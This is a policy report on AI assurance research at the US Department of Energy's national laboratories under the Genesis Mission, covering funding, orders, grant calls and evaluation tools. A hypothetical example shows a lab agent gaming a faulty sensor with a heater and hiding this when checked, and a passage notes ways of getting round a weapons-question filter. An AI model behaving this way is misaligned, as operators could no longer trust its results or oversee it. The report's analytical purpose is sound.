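# AI Assurance Research at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratories after the Genesis Mission

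## The laboratories, the Genesis Mission and the kinds of AI assurance

AI assurance is research and testing that give justified confidence that an AI system does what it should, within stated limits. Scientists at the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories use AI to help maintain the country's nuclear weapons, operate particle accelerators and supercomputers, and model reactors and the electricity grid. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the department to speed up this use of AI through a programme called the Genesis Mission. A laboratory needs more assurance as it relies more on AI, but a hurried programme may also take the staff, computers and money that assurance requires.

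### The department and its laboratories

Three under secretaries have run the department since a reorganisation in November 2025, according to E&E News' *Wright overhauls DOE, reflecting shift in US energy priorities*. One covers energy, one covers science, and the third covers national security and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. The reorganisation came four days before the Genesis order and also created an office for AI and quantum technologies, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted.

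Every laboratory has a steward, the office in Washington that oversees it. The Office of Science oversees ten, from single-purpose sites such as Fermilab (particle physics) to broad ones such as Argonne, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. NNSA oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design nuclear weapons and certify the stockpile. Other offices oversee the remaining four: Idaho (reactors), Savannah River (nuclear clean-up), the National Energy Technology Laboratory (mostly fossil fuels) and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, until recently the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

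Contractors run all of these laboratories for the government except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run. The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and the Department of Energy's *2024 Corporate Overview* credits it with much of the laboratories' lasting vitality. In 2020 the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counted 16 such centres under the department. Each year the Office of Science grades the contractors at its ten laboratories, and the grade determines their fee and can extend their contracts. The department can therefore influence a laboratory's priorities without changing its research budget.

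Most laboratory money comes from the department's own programmes. Congress appropriates it for purposes such as fusion or weapons maintenance, and a programme office uses it to buy work from the laboratories. Other agencies and companies can also buy work through Strategic Partnership Projects. The federal acquisition rule *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects* requires these sponsors to reimburse the full cost. The Department of Energy's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science* also bars work that would hinder the department's own mission. A defence agency that wants a laboratory to test an AI system would normally pay this way.

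The laboratories have the most say over a smaller source of funding, laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD). Each laboratory adds a percentage to the cost of its work, whoever the client is, and spends the money on projects that its own staff propose. The department must agree to each project before it starts. By statute, the rate is between 5 and 7 percent at the NNSA laboratories and at most 6 percent elsewhere. LDRD lets a laboratory study a subject such as misaligned AI before any programme office has asked for it.

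The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) gives the costs of each laboratory. Added up by steward, they look like this:

| Steward | Laboratories | Work for the department | Work for other clients | LDRD | LDRD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | 3 | $9.81 billion | $2.12 billion | $669 million | 5.6% |
| Office of Science | 10 | $7.12 billion | $1.15 billion | $232 million | 2.8% |
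| Other offices | 4 | $2.75 billion | $0.74 billion | $106 million | 3.0% |
| All | 17 | $19.68 billion | $4.01 billion | $1,007 million | 4.25% |

The three weapons laboratories account for half of the costs and two thirds of the money that laboratories direct themselves. Outside work is also unevenly distributed, making up 29 percent of costs at Sandia and 30 percent at Idaho, but 2 percent at Fermilab. Fiscal year 2025 ended eight weeks before the Genesis order, so the table describes the system just before the programme began.

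Funding may shift further towards the weapons laboratories. In the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026), the administration requests $13.9 billion for the three NNSA laboratories, 27 percent more than Congress enacted for 2026. It requests $6.4 billion for the ten science laboratories, a cut of 14 percent. The National Laboratory of the Rockies would lose about half its budget, according to pv magazine usa's *Trump DOE proposes 52% budget cut for National Laboratory of the Rockies* (2026). Congress will decide the final budgets, but AI teams at Argonne, a science laboratory, and Los Alamos, an NNSA laboratory, are planning for rather different levels of funding.

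### What the Genesis Mission is

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the programme and gives the president's science adviser general leadership of it across the government. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, in charge.

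The order centres on the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), a shared system of computing, data and models. It requires the Platform to offer supercomputers and secure cloud computing, access to scientific data, and tools for prediction, simulation and design. The Platform must also offer foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks), agents (AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps, such as running code or an instrument), and equipment that lets AI take part in experiments and manufacturing. This equipment matters a good deal for assurance because physical errors by a robot call for different safeguards than wrong answers on a screen.

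An executive order reassigns responsibilities but, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, it cannot supply money or legal authority. Congress had already appropriated $150 million in 2025 for AI partnerships between laboratories and companies, according to the *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025) by Hill Heat, a site openly hostile to the administration.

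The programme's best-known aim is for American research and engineering to become twice as productive, and have twice the impact, within ten years. This goal comes from the press release the Department of Energy issued on the same day as the order, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), and does not appear in the order itself. Gil repeated the aim in June 2026, as Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reported. There is no agreed measure of how productive a country's science is. For individual grants, the department uses a narrower measure called "AI advantage", the measured gain in a research workflow from using AI, which grant teams have to demonstrate.

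Two laboratory-led teams do much of the building for the Genesis Mission, and NNSA funds a parallel set of teams, according to Department of Energy slides from March 2026. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) makes reusable software and methods for AI models. Its teams include ones for model evaluation, safety and security, agents, reasoning across several types of data, and AI self-improvement. In Genesis documents, a self-improving model is one that updates automatically as new data arrive, not necessarily one that designs its successor, as AI researchers often use the phrase.

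The American Science Cloud delivers the results to users. It offers catalogues of data and models, computing for training and running the models, and a common framework for agents, which includes what the slides label "telemetry & control". It also handles logins, access rights and allocations of computer time. An expert group from across the department is working out how to vet users. The first infrastructure partners include the supercomputing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, and much smaller facilities such as a grid-simulation system at the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

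The scientific work is organised around 26 problems in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. They range from fusion power and quantum algorithms to predicting water supply, cleaning up nuclear waste and tracing the origin of radioactive material. The department's main call for grant proposals includes seventeen of them and adds four topics that cut across fields, one of which is cybersecurity for AI-driven science. NNSA is handling the security-focused challenges through a separate mechanism. Outsiders can therefore learn much less about that part of the programme, although it includes some of the uses where an AI failure would do the most harm.

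Companies supply a large part of the AI. The first list of collaborators on the department's website included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, IBM, Nvidia and AMD. On 18 December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, Power Magazine reported. The department has since launched a membership body, the Genesis Mission Consortium, with working groups on subjects that include building and validating models. New computers also come through partnerships: Lux with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia. Partners also give Genesis researchers access to their models, including some frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and are usually built by private companies. A laboratory can test a partner's frontier model but may know little about how the company trained it.

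The order came with a tight calendar. Counting from the signature, the department had until 23 January 2026 to name at least 20 challenges, until 24 March to pick the first data and models, and until 21 August to try to show the Platform working on at least one challenge. A report to the president was due after a year and is due annually from then on. The grants kept a similar pace:

- On 17 March 2026 the department issued its call for proposals, covering 21 areas and worth about $294 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). The first applications were due six weeks later.
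- On 22 July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).
- On 8 October it added twelve of the larger, three-year awards and six small ones, and put the first year's total at 297 projects.
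- On 20 November, a year in, Gil denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis, in an interview for Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The Department of Energy's October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), also changed the department's vocabulary. The department now often writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where it used to write "AI". It uses the term for tools that design enzymes or help to run accelerators, and for work on geothermal reservoirs. In AI safety, superintelligence usually means a system far better than people at nearly everything, and much of the worry about misaligned AI concerns such systems.

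### Five questions about an AI system

Words such as "trustworthy", "safe" and "secure" appear on very different sorts of research, and counting them would give a poor idea of what the laboratories do. It is more useful to ask what a piece of research is trying to find out. Nearly all of AI assurance comes down to five questions:

1. Correctness: is the system's output correct, and how sure is it?
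2. Explanation: why did it produce that output?
3. Security: does it withstand attack?
4. Misuse: can people use it to do harm?
5. Misalignment: does it pursue the aims its operators intended, even when nobody is watching?

Apart from explanation, the questions differ in the source of the problem. In a failure of correctness, the model is wrong without anyone intending harm, perhaps because it was trained on too few examples. Security concerns an outsider who interferes with the system by planting false training data or hiding instructions in a document that the system will read. In misuse, the system does what its user asks, but the user intends harm. In misalignment, the system is capable of the job but works towards something else, even though its users are honest and no attacker is present.

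Explanation is a separate question here because scientists often want to know why a model gave an answer for its own sake. If a model predicts that an alloy will resist heat, the reason may be more useful than the alloy itself. One could still argue for folding explanation into the other questions, since it can help with any of them and doesn't correspond to a particular kind of failure. Two families of methods provide explanations. Explainability methods identify which inputs or features led to a model's output. Interpretability methods study a model's internal workings to find what it computes and why.

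The same method can help answer several different questions. Evaluation, which measures an AI system's skill, reliability or danger on defined tasks, is used for nearly all of them. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do, is most obviously a security method, but people also use it to test whether models will help with a weapon or deceive their operators. Three difficult cases show where the boundaries between the questions are.

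#### A reactor model with error bars

A surrogate model is a fast AI model that approximates a slow physical simulation. The department hopes to use surrogates, among other tools, to bring reactors into service in half the time and cut their operating costs by more than half. Suppose engineers run a full reactor simulation 5,000 times and train a surrogate on 4,000 of the runs. For any new design, the surrogate predicts the highest temperature in the fuel, with an error bar that should contain the simulation's result 95% of the time. The engineers check this on the other 1,000 runs. If about 950 of the results fall inside their error bars, the bars are reliable, at least for designs like those in the training runs. If only 700 do, the bars are too narrow, even if the predictions are accurate on average.

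This is uncertainty quantification, which means attaching to a model's output a tested estimate of how wrong it may be. It only partly answers the correctness question, because the simulation may differ from a real reactor, and comparing the surrogate with the simulation cannot show that.

The same error bars can also help with security. Someone who feeds the surrogate false readings may push it into conditions that were not in its training data, and a sudden widening of the error bar would warn the operator. But a careful attacker would look for false readings that keep the bar narrow. The engineers can't use the count of 950 in 1,000 to judge how well the error bars would work against such an attacker, because none of the 1,000 runs involved one. They would need a new experiment in which someone tries to fool the model. That would be a security experiment, even though the software is unchanged.

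Misalignment hardly comes into it. A surrogate turns some numbers into other numbers and takes no actions. It has no aims to get wrong.

#### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

Consider a small model that screens questions sent to a chatbot and blocks those that seek help with building a nuclear weapon. It is meant to prevent misuse, but its builders will first want to know how often it errs, which again looks like a question of correctness. If one question in 100,000 is dangerous, a million questions will include about ten dangerous ones. A filter that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest will stop nine or ten dangerous questions, along with about 10,000 harmless ones from students, journalists and reactor engineers. Only about one in a thousand of the questions it blocks will be dangerous.

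People will then try to get around the filter by asking in code or splitting a question into harmless-looking pieces. Whether these tricks work is a security question. The boundary between security and misuse is the least clear of those between the categories, because a person who attacks a filter usually wants to misuse the model behind it. Measuring how much a chatbot could help a bomb-maker is misuse research, and looking for disguised questions that the filter lets through is security research, but many projects do both. Separate spending estimates for the two will therefore be uncertain.

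None of this addresses misalignment, because the filter examines what people want from the model. The model could pass every question about plutonium to a human reviewer and still work against its users in some other task. An engineer could use the same technique, and nearly the same code, for misalignment research by training a filter to read an agent's own plans for signs of deception.

#### An agent and a faulty sensor

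One of the 26 challenges is to build autonomous laboratories, in which AI proposes experiments, robots carry them out and the AI uses the results to propose the next ones. In a hypothetical example, an agent mixes coatings for solar cells, and a light sensor scores each coating but reads too high when it is warm. The agent discovers that running a nearby heater before each measurement raises the score. Its scores then climb for weeks without the coatings improving.

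This is misalignment, which in this report means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or operators did not intend. No attacker broke the sensor, and the scientists who set the task wanted a better solar cell, but the agent pursued a higher score. One could also call this a failure of correctness, since the readings are wrong, but the agent correctly predicts that heat will raise the score, and its predictions would do very well in a test against the sensor.

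Replacing the broken sensor would fix this particular problem, but the laboratory would still not know whether the agent will exploit the next fault it comes across. This matters because an agent that runs thousands of experiments will come across many faults.

The words "even when nobody is watching" matter here too. One agent might learn by trial and error to use the heater and do it every time, so that a technician who looked would catch it within the hour. Another might write in its notes that the sensor reads high when warm, and leave the heater off on days when a technician checks the coatings by hand. Both are misaligned, but inspecting the second agent is useless as evidence of how it behaves at other times. Ordinary testing assumes that a system acts the same way in the test as outside it. Work on the other four questions can mostly rely on that assumption.

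### Classing a project by its question

In all three cases the same tool served more than one purpose, so a project's category depends on the question its team is trying to answer rather than on the tool. A team that develops ways to detect failing sensors, so that laboratory data are accurate, is working on correctness, even if its software would also have exposed the agent with the heater. A team that plants a faulty sensor to see whether an agent reports it or exploits it is working on misalignment.

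Counting research by its stated purpose excludes from the misalignment total any work on uncertainty or interpretability that also helps with misalignment. Counting everything of possible use would be worse, because almost any study of how a model behaves could someday help with misalignment. The subject would then appear well funded wherever anyone tests AI.

A large project can involve several assurance questions. For nuclear emergencies, the department wants a system that combines radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports and keeps learning as data come in. The plan includes risk estimates that reflect uncertainty, which concern correctness, and "rigorous red-teaming", which most naturally concerns security. It also includes records of human approval that an auditor can check, which could guard against an error, an intruder or a misaligned system. These parts can be classified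 under different questions if the budget separates them. Otherwise, someone has to judge the project's main purpose and classify it by that.

A team's name may not show which problems it works on. The name of ModCon's "safety and security" team would fit work on stolen passwords, dangerous chemistry or agents that deceive their operators.

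## What laws, orders and funding calls ask about trustworthiness

The texts that created the Genesis Mission and set its funding terms require a good deal of security and very little testing of the AI itself. Trump's order and section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending law of July 2025, bind the department. In the other texts, the department invites proposals or advice. A statute binds the department until Congress changes it, but a president can cancel an order at any time, and a funding call binds only the teams that want the money. In these texts, "shall" creates a duty, "encouraged" leaves a choice, and "may" gives permission.

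### Security, vetting and the annual report

Most of the safeguards in the order, as published in the Federal Register, protect the Platform from outsiders. Section 3 requires the Secretary of Energy to follow the rules on classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. It also requires an inventory of the first data and models, with records of their origin, and a plan for bringing in outside data with "risk-based cybersecurity measures". The records of origin can help a laboratory trace planted training data, though keeping them is also ordinary good practice.

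Section 5 of the order requires the department to set "uniform and stringent" rules for outside collaborators who use its data, models and computers, and to vet users to "the highest standards". The order only encourages other agencies that contribute data to adopt suitable security measures.

These duties mainly concern security. They also give some protection against misuse, because vetting keeps some ill-intentioned people away from powerful tools. Vetting applies to people and organisations, so an engineer from a partner company needs approval to log in, but the order does not require any test of the company's model before a laboratory relies on it. The term "supply chain security" could perhaps be stretched to cover a backdoor hidden in a purchased model, but it would be much harder to apply it to a model that is bad at chemistry.

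One clause of the order comes closer to addressing the AI's own behaviour. It required the department to review, by 22 July 2026, the laboratories and factories where robots could work under AI direction, including the "technical and operational standards needed". Such standards could cover what a robot may heat, mix or move without a person's approval, but the order does not require anyone to write or adopt them.

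Section 6 requires the secretary to report to the president every year on six subjects:

1. the Platform's operational status and capabilities
2. progress in connecting the laboratories and other research partners
3. users, including students and their training
4. research results, such as publications and prototypes
5. partnerships with companies and what came of them
6. any legal powers or help from other agencies that the programme needs

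None of these subjects requires an error rate, an accident count or a safety test result. The department could volunteer such figures under the first or fourth subject, and could use the sixth to ask for help with testing, but a report that omitted reliability would still comply. Agencies tend to collect the numbers their superiors expect, so the omission may affect what the laboratories measure during the year as well as what the president reads at the end of it. Apart from the heading of section 6, the order mentions evaluation only once, when it says that AI agents are to evaluate the outcomes of experiments.

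The order names six fields for the national challenges, from manufacturing to semiconductors. Trustworthy AI is not one of them, but the list is open-ended and the secretary has to update the challenges every year, so the department could add AI assurance as a separate challenge. Outsiders cannot compel it to do so, because section 7 rules out any right they could enforce in court.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the department to develop tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models, including their ability to contribute to nuclear, chemical and biological threats. Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025, and the Genesis order did not restore that requirement.

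### A law that requires release but not testing

Section 50404 requires the department to mobilise the laboratories to work with industry on preparing the department's scientific data for AI, and to "initiate seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models" that use those data. AGORA's archive of AI policy texts reproduces the section as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025). Congress appropriated $150 million for this work, available until 30 September 2026. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports the same sum and a separate $115 million in the same law for AI at NNSA.

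The section defines "American science cloud" and "artificial intelligence" but not "self-improving", so the term is not limited to models that only update on new data. Even those are harder to test than a fixed model. Suppose a laboratory tests a materials model in January and finds its error bars reliable. If the model retrains every week, by March the laboratory is using a version that nobody has tested. The laboratory would have to repeat the test after each update or limit how much an update can change the model, but Congress did not require it to do either.

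The law did require the department to provide the models to the scientific community through the American Science Cloud, which by the law's definition must comply with "legal, regulatory, and privacy standards". This compliance requirement is the only safeguard in the section. The department could still have spent some of the $150 million on testing, since an effort to build a model reasonably includes checking it. But testing had to compete for that money with data preparation and model building, which the law names.

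### What the department asked of ModCon and its partners

The first call for proposals under this law came in August 2025, three months before the Genesis order, and led to ModCon. The Department of Energy's *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025) offered up to $30 million over two years and gave the laboratories 24 days to apply. It required one team to set standards for data, another to run experiments on how scientists can use AI most productively, and a third to handle intellectual property and partnerships.

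Trustworthiness appears later in the funding call, in a list of tools that applicants "are encouraged to" consider developing. One item concerns explainable AI. The department distinguished global methods, which aim to make a whole model interpretable, from local methods, which explain a single output. Methods of either kind should also represent "scientifically meaningful knowledge limits and/or uncertainties".

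Meeting that condition takes more than an ordinary explanation. For example, a model might predict whether a molecule is toxic and highlight the atoms that led to its answer. The highlighting may look just as convincing for a molecule unlike anything in the training data. To meet the department's description, the method would also have to warn the chemist that the molecule is unlike the training data.

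Applicants could ignore the suggestion, though. The published review questions cover scientific merit, management, staff, budget and data sharing, and the first is about improving the productivity of research. None is specifically about how applicants would find out where their models fail, although a good reviewer might press for testing under the question of whether the methods are likely to lead to "scientifically valid conclusions".

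The laboratories went beyond what the call required. ModCon now has teams for model evaluation and for safety and security, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026). The lack of a requirement is therefore weak evidence that nobody is doing the work. It matters more when money or time runs short, because a laboratory can drop a voluntary team more easily than a required one.

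In November 2025, eleven days before the order, the department asked companies and research organisations how it should set up partnerships to build the models. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) includes a question about the best ways to evaluate the models "to demonstrate their improved capabilities".

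A test for improvement can miss changes in how reliably a model flags its likely errors. Suppose an old model correctly predicts the strength of 80 alloys in 100, and a new one correctly predicts 90. The new model is more accurate, but it may be confident about all ten of its errors, while the old one flagged most of its 20 as uncertain. An engineer might reasonably prefer the old model. The department's wording allows a test that would reveal this difference but doesn't call for one.

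The same request for information covers foreign influence in much more detail. Its appendix lists nine kinds of event that partners would have to report in advance, including new directors, foreign investors and the use of drone parts from certain countries. The request has no similar list for changes in a model's behaviour. It imposes no duties, and the appendix deals only with research security, but the list still shows which risks the department already had procedures for.

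### Trust as an optional topic in the 2026 grant call

The main grant call, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), offers far more openings. Each of its 21 topics is divided into focus areas, and applicants for the small first awards choose one. These are among the focus areas that deal most directly with trust:

| Focus area | What the department wants | Question |
|---|---|---|
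| Trustworthy AI for scientific software | Coding tools with correctness guarantees, reproducible results and uncertainty estimates | Correctness |
| Trustworthy mathematical and symbolic reasoning | Foundation models with provably better mathematical abilities | Correctness |
| Uncertainty in grid models | Studies of how AI can expand or reduce uncertainty in grid planning and operation | Correctness |
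| Adversarial robustness and resilience | AI tools that probe scientific models for weaknesses and then harden them | Security |
| Data provenance and integrity | Tools that detect tampering in very large datasets | Security |
| Real-time attack detection | Systems that notice an attack on a model and limit the damage | Security |

The cybersecurity topic, which contains the last three, has the firmest language. A team working on robustness must use benchmarks to show that its defences work and how much they reduce the model's accuracy. A detection system must recognise at least three kinds of attack: those that degrade a model's accuracy, those that plant a backdoor and those that steer it towards false scientific conclusions. These testing requirements apply only to teams that choose the topic.

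"Trustworthy" has a less demanding meaning in the topic on scientific reasoning. The department says language models lack "rigorous, verifiable" reasoning and wants models that are provably better at mathematics. Users don't need to trust a derivation that a computer can check. But a model that solves more problems than its predecessor, though more useful, may be no better at flagging the ones it cannot solve. The same topic calls for agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results on their own, but none of its three focus areas covers supervising them.

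Misalignment is missing from the topics where one would expect it, the four that cut across scientific fields (sixteen focus areas) and the one on autonomous laboratories (five). None of these 21 focus areas covers whether an AI system pursues aims that its operators did not intend. The attack detectors come closest technically, since software that monitors a model for signs of tampering could also monitor it for signs of deception. But the department asks for systems that detect adversaries, and one built to that description could easily miss an agent that exploits a faulty sensor without outside help. A team could propose a study of misalignment under the autonomous laboratories topic, but would have to convince reviewers that it fits.

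Some scientific topics make assurance a condition of the work. The nuclear energy topic calls for "explainable AI solutions" for designing and running reactors, and applicants are expected to keep to rigorous standards of traceability, validation and human oversight. The materials topic calls for learning systems that are "interpretable" and "trustworthy". The nuclear wording is stronger because it describes how engineers should work, and the nuclear industry has long required people to document and check their calculations.

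The scoring encourages teams to put AI advantage ahead of testing their models. For fundamental research, the most important review criterion includes how well a project achieves AI advantage. After six months, each of the first projects is judged on its progress towards that advantage, and only a small fraction will continue to a three-year award. If a team spends two of those months looking for failures in its own model, it has only four months left to show a gain.

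Teams may, however, propose their own measures of AI advantage. A team could argue that a surrogate model with reliable error bars is an advance over an equally fast model without them. That argument is plausible, since the department lists predictive power, scientific insight and faster experiments as examples of success, but whether it is accepted would depend largely on the reviewers.

Reviewers of applied projects must consider whether the testing is rigorous and representative of realistic operating conditions. Reviewers of fundamental research consider the experimental design and the risks to the project, but they are not asked an equivalent question about testing in use. The developer of a new battery process therefore probably has to defend its tests more explicitly than a team building a general reasoning model.

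Further conditions in the call affect research on misuse. All work must be publishable, and applications may not contain restricted nuclear data. These rules exclude much of the testing needed to find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. Award holders must also comply with a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop people from buying dangerous sequences but does not cover the models that might design them.

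When the Department of Energy revised the call in April 2026, it closed a dozen focus areas to applications for the larger awards, according to its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). None were in software, reasoning, cybersecurity or nuclear energy, so the trust topics stayed open. The revision also allowed officials to consider whether computing was available when choosing between projects. This could hurt assurance teams that need to run a large model thousands of times to find rare failures, or help those that work with small models.

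### The AI Action Plan gives the lead to others

The administration had already set out a broader programme of research on trustworthy AI in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. One heading in the plan covers interpretability, control (keeping an AI system within set limits) and robustness. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the plan calls for a new research programme on these subjects under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious technology. The plan's reasoning, as Breaking Defense quotes it, is that AI is hard to use where lives are at stake because experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output".

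The Department of Energy has a much smaller role under that heading. It is one of several agencies the Pentagon is supposed to work with on AI hackathons, where outside experts try to find flaws in AI systems.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also includes evaluation among its priorities. The plan gives the main role in evaluation to the Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They are to publish guidance for agencies that evaluate AI and develop the science of measuring it. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation are to invest in testbeds, controlled settings where people can try out AI systems, for fields such as farming, transport and health care.

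The department may still have reason to fund misalignment research, although DARPA has that job and two agencies paying for the same work would waste money. A defence programme might not study an agent that runs a chemistry laboratory for months at a time, whereas the national laboratories have the equipment to study one and face the problem themselves. The plan is also only a set of recommendations, with no funding of its own.

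Trump's order cites the plan on the need to invest in AI-enabled science, and the department's request for information cites it in connection with "global dominance in AI". Neither mentions the plan's heading on interpretability and control.

### Bills that would create a testing duty

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed going further in the Department of Energy AI Act, introduced in July 2024. The bill would have given legal backing to an earlier departmental initiative, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, at about $2.4 billion a year for five years. It would also have required a programme to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI systems, as well as research centres and computing. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Genesis now covers much of the same scientific agenda, but its order contains no such risk programme.

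The TEST AI Act is narrower. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, the home of Los Alamos and Sandia's main site, introduced versions in 2023 and 2025. The bill would have NIST and the department cooperate on testbeds for evaluating AI systems, so that standards could draw on the laboratories' computers and expertise. It would not require companies to take part before selling a model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the department 90 days to set up a compulsory evaluation programme for advanced AI systems. The bill defines these mainly by the use of more than 10^26 calculations in training. Before deploying such a system, developers would have to join the programme and hand over information such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves)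 on request, but they would not have to pass a test. Developers who broke the rules when deploying a system would be fined at least $1 million a day. Unlike the Genesis order, the bill addresses misalignment directly, because the programme would test for loss of control and for "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from its operators.

The department has some qualifications for that job, including supercomputers, staff with security clearances and long experience of keeping dangerous knowledge secret. But it also has a conflict of interest, because several of the companies it would police are partners in Genesis, and a laboratory that depends on a company's model for its research may hesitate to report that model's faults. A developer that learns to train more efficiently could also build a very capable model without reaching the threshold, and most specialised scientific models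 would fall far below it. The department could therefore have a strict duty to test companies' chatbots but no comparable duty to test a surrogate model that its own engineers use to design a reactor.

Neither the TEST AI Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has become law. Both will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

Newer proposals in Congress put less weight on compulsory testing by the department. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February, devotes its first title to standards, evaluation tools and testbeds, all described as voluntary. In the U.S. House of Representatives, a 2026 bill text on Representative Ted Lieu's website opens with standards, testing and evaluation, starting with CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre. Representative Jay Obernolte's discussion draft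 of June 2026, *The Great American AI Act*, would also set rules for frontier AI, but it is not yet a bill.

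## Evaluation and uncertainty in scientific models

Neither the Genesis order nor the 2025 law requires anyone to test the AI, but the laboratories do a fair amount of testing, mostly for correctness. Evaluation is harder in science than in most fields because scientists often want to use models on questions that nobody has answered.

A chemist looking for a better catalyst than any known one has no reference answer against which to check a model's proposal. An evaluator must use substitutes, such as old problems with known answers, physical laws that any correct answer must obey, a slower simulation or an expert's opinion. Any of these can mislead. A model may have seen the old problem during training, and a prediction that conserves energy can still be wrong. A new experiment is better evidence but may take weeks. Some abilities have no answer key even in principle. Scientific creativity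 is one, because a request for original ideas has many good answers. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), from Brookhaven National Laboratory, studied this ability with a test called SciAidanBench.

### Skill, reliability and speed

An evaluator may want to show that a model is skilled, that it is reliable, or that it speeds up research. If an agent gets a calculation right 60 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8 percent chance of succeeding every time. A mathematician with proof-checking software can discard the failures, so one success is enough, but an engineer who can't tell a good run from a bad one needs every run to be right.

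Even a skilled agent may not save time. An agent might take five minutes to do a calculation that takes a scientist four hours. But if the scientist needs three hours to check each result, and has to redo one calculation in four from scratch, the average time per calculation is four hours and five minutes.

The Department of Energy groups all these aims under the heading "Evaluation and Assurance". Its *Genesis Mission Models Team* says this work covers productivity gains as well as each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety. ModCon divides the work between an evaluation team, which tests models, and a best-practices team, which is supposed to "rigorously evaluate then optimize" how AI accelerates research, according to the department's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026).

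In spring 2026, there was still little evidence of how much time AI agents save. In *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections*, ModCon's deputy director, Corley (2026), described an agent at an April hackathon that moved a scientific program from one supercomputer to another, fixed six errors on the way and then ran a training job in 55 minutes. Nobody timed a person doing the same job, so the time saved is unknown. The hackathon also exposed a reliability problem, as agents confused stalled computing jobs with running ones.

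### ModCon's test harness

Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley leads ModCon's evaluation team, which has nine members from five laboratories. The team presented its system at a public meeting in April 2026, and the slides are in the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026). An evaluation goes like this:

1. A team supplies a model, or a whole chain of agents, and a benchmark made up of tasks, data and rules for scoring.
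2. A test harness, the software that runs the model through the tasks, collects its answers.
3. The harness produces performance metrics such as accuracy, along with logs of what happened.
4. An audit looks for unusual errors, including odd responses, failures on rare cases and answers that break a known constraint.
5. Experts in the subject review the results with the help of charts.
6. The results go to a leaderboard and to the team that works on self-improving models.

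The audit matters most when errors are rare. Suppose a model predicts reactor coolant temperatures to within five degrees in 980 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 98 percent. An audit might find that 15 of the 20 errors occur during start-up, and that in two of them the model predicts that the coolant loses heat as it passes through a hot core. An engineer would probably still use the model for steady operation but not for start-up.

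In April the evaluation team described its system as a peer reviewer that would "ultimately" involve human experts, so expert review was probably not yet fully in place. Corley reported that by 12 May the harness had worked from start to finish on the American Science Cloud and a leaderboard was running at a development address. The software for registering new models was not yet connected to the catalogue.

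To put a benchmark on the leaderboard, a team has to specify the software, problem, data and metrics, and provide a reference solution. The benchmarks include tests of scientific programming, surrogate models for electronics and agents for particle accelerators. These rules make scores comparable, but requiring a reference solution limits the leaderboard to problems that somebody has already solved. A high rank is therefore good evidence of skill on known problems but weaker evidence of skill on new ones. A ranking by average score could also put a model with a few severe errors at the top, and users might not know about those errors unless they also saw the audit.

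### Cards, and what the model teams want

ModCon also documents models and agents on standard forms called cards. It had more than 330 cards in April and more than 350 in May. According to the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*, a model card records who built the model, what data went into it, how its developers evaluated it and what its limitations are. An agent card adds the tools an agent can use, the access it needs and any safety considerations.

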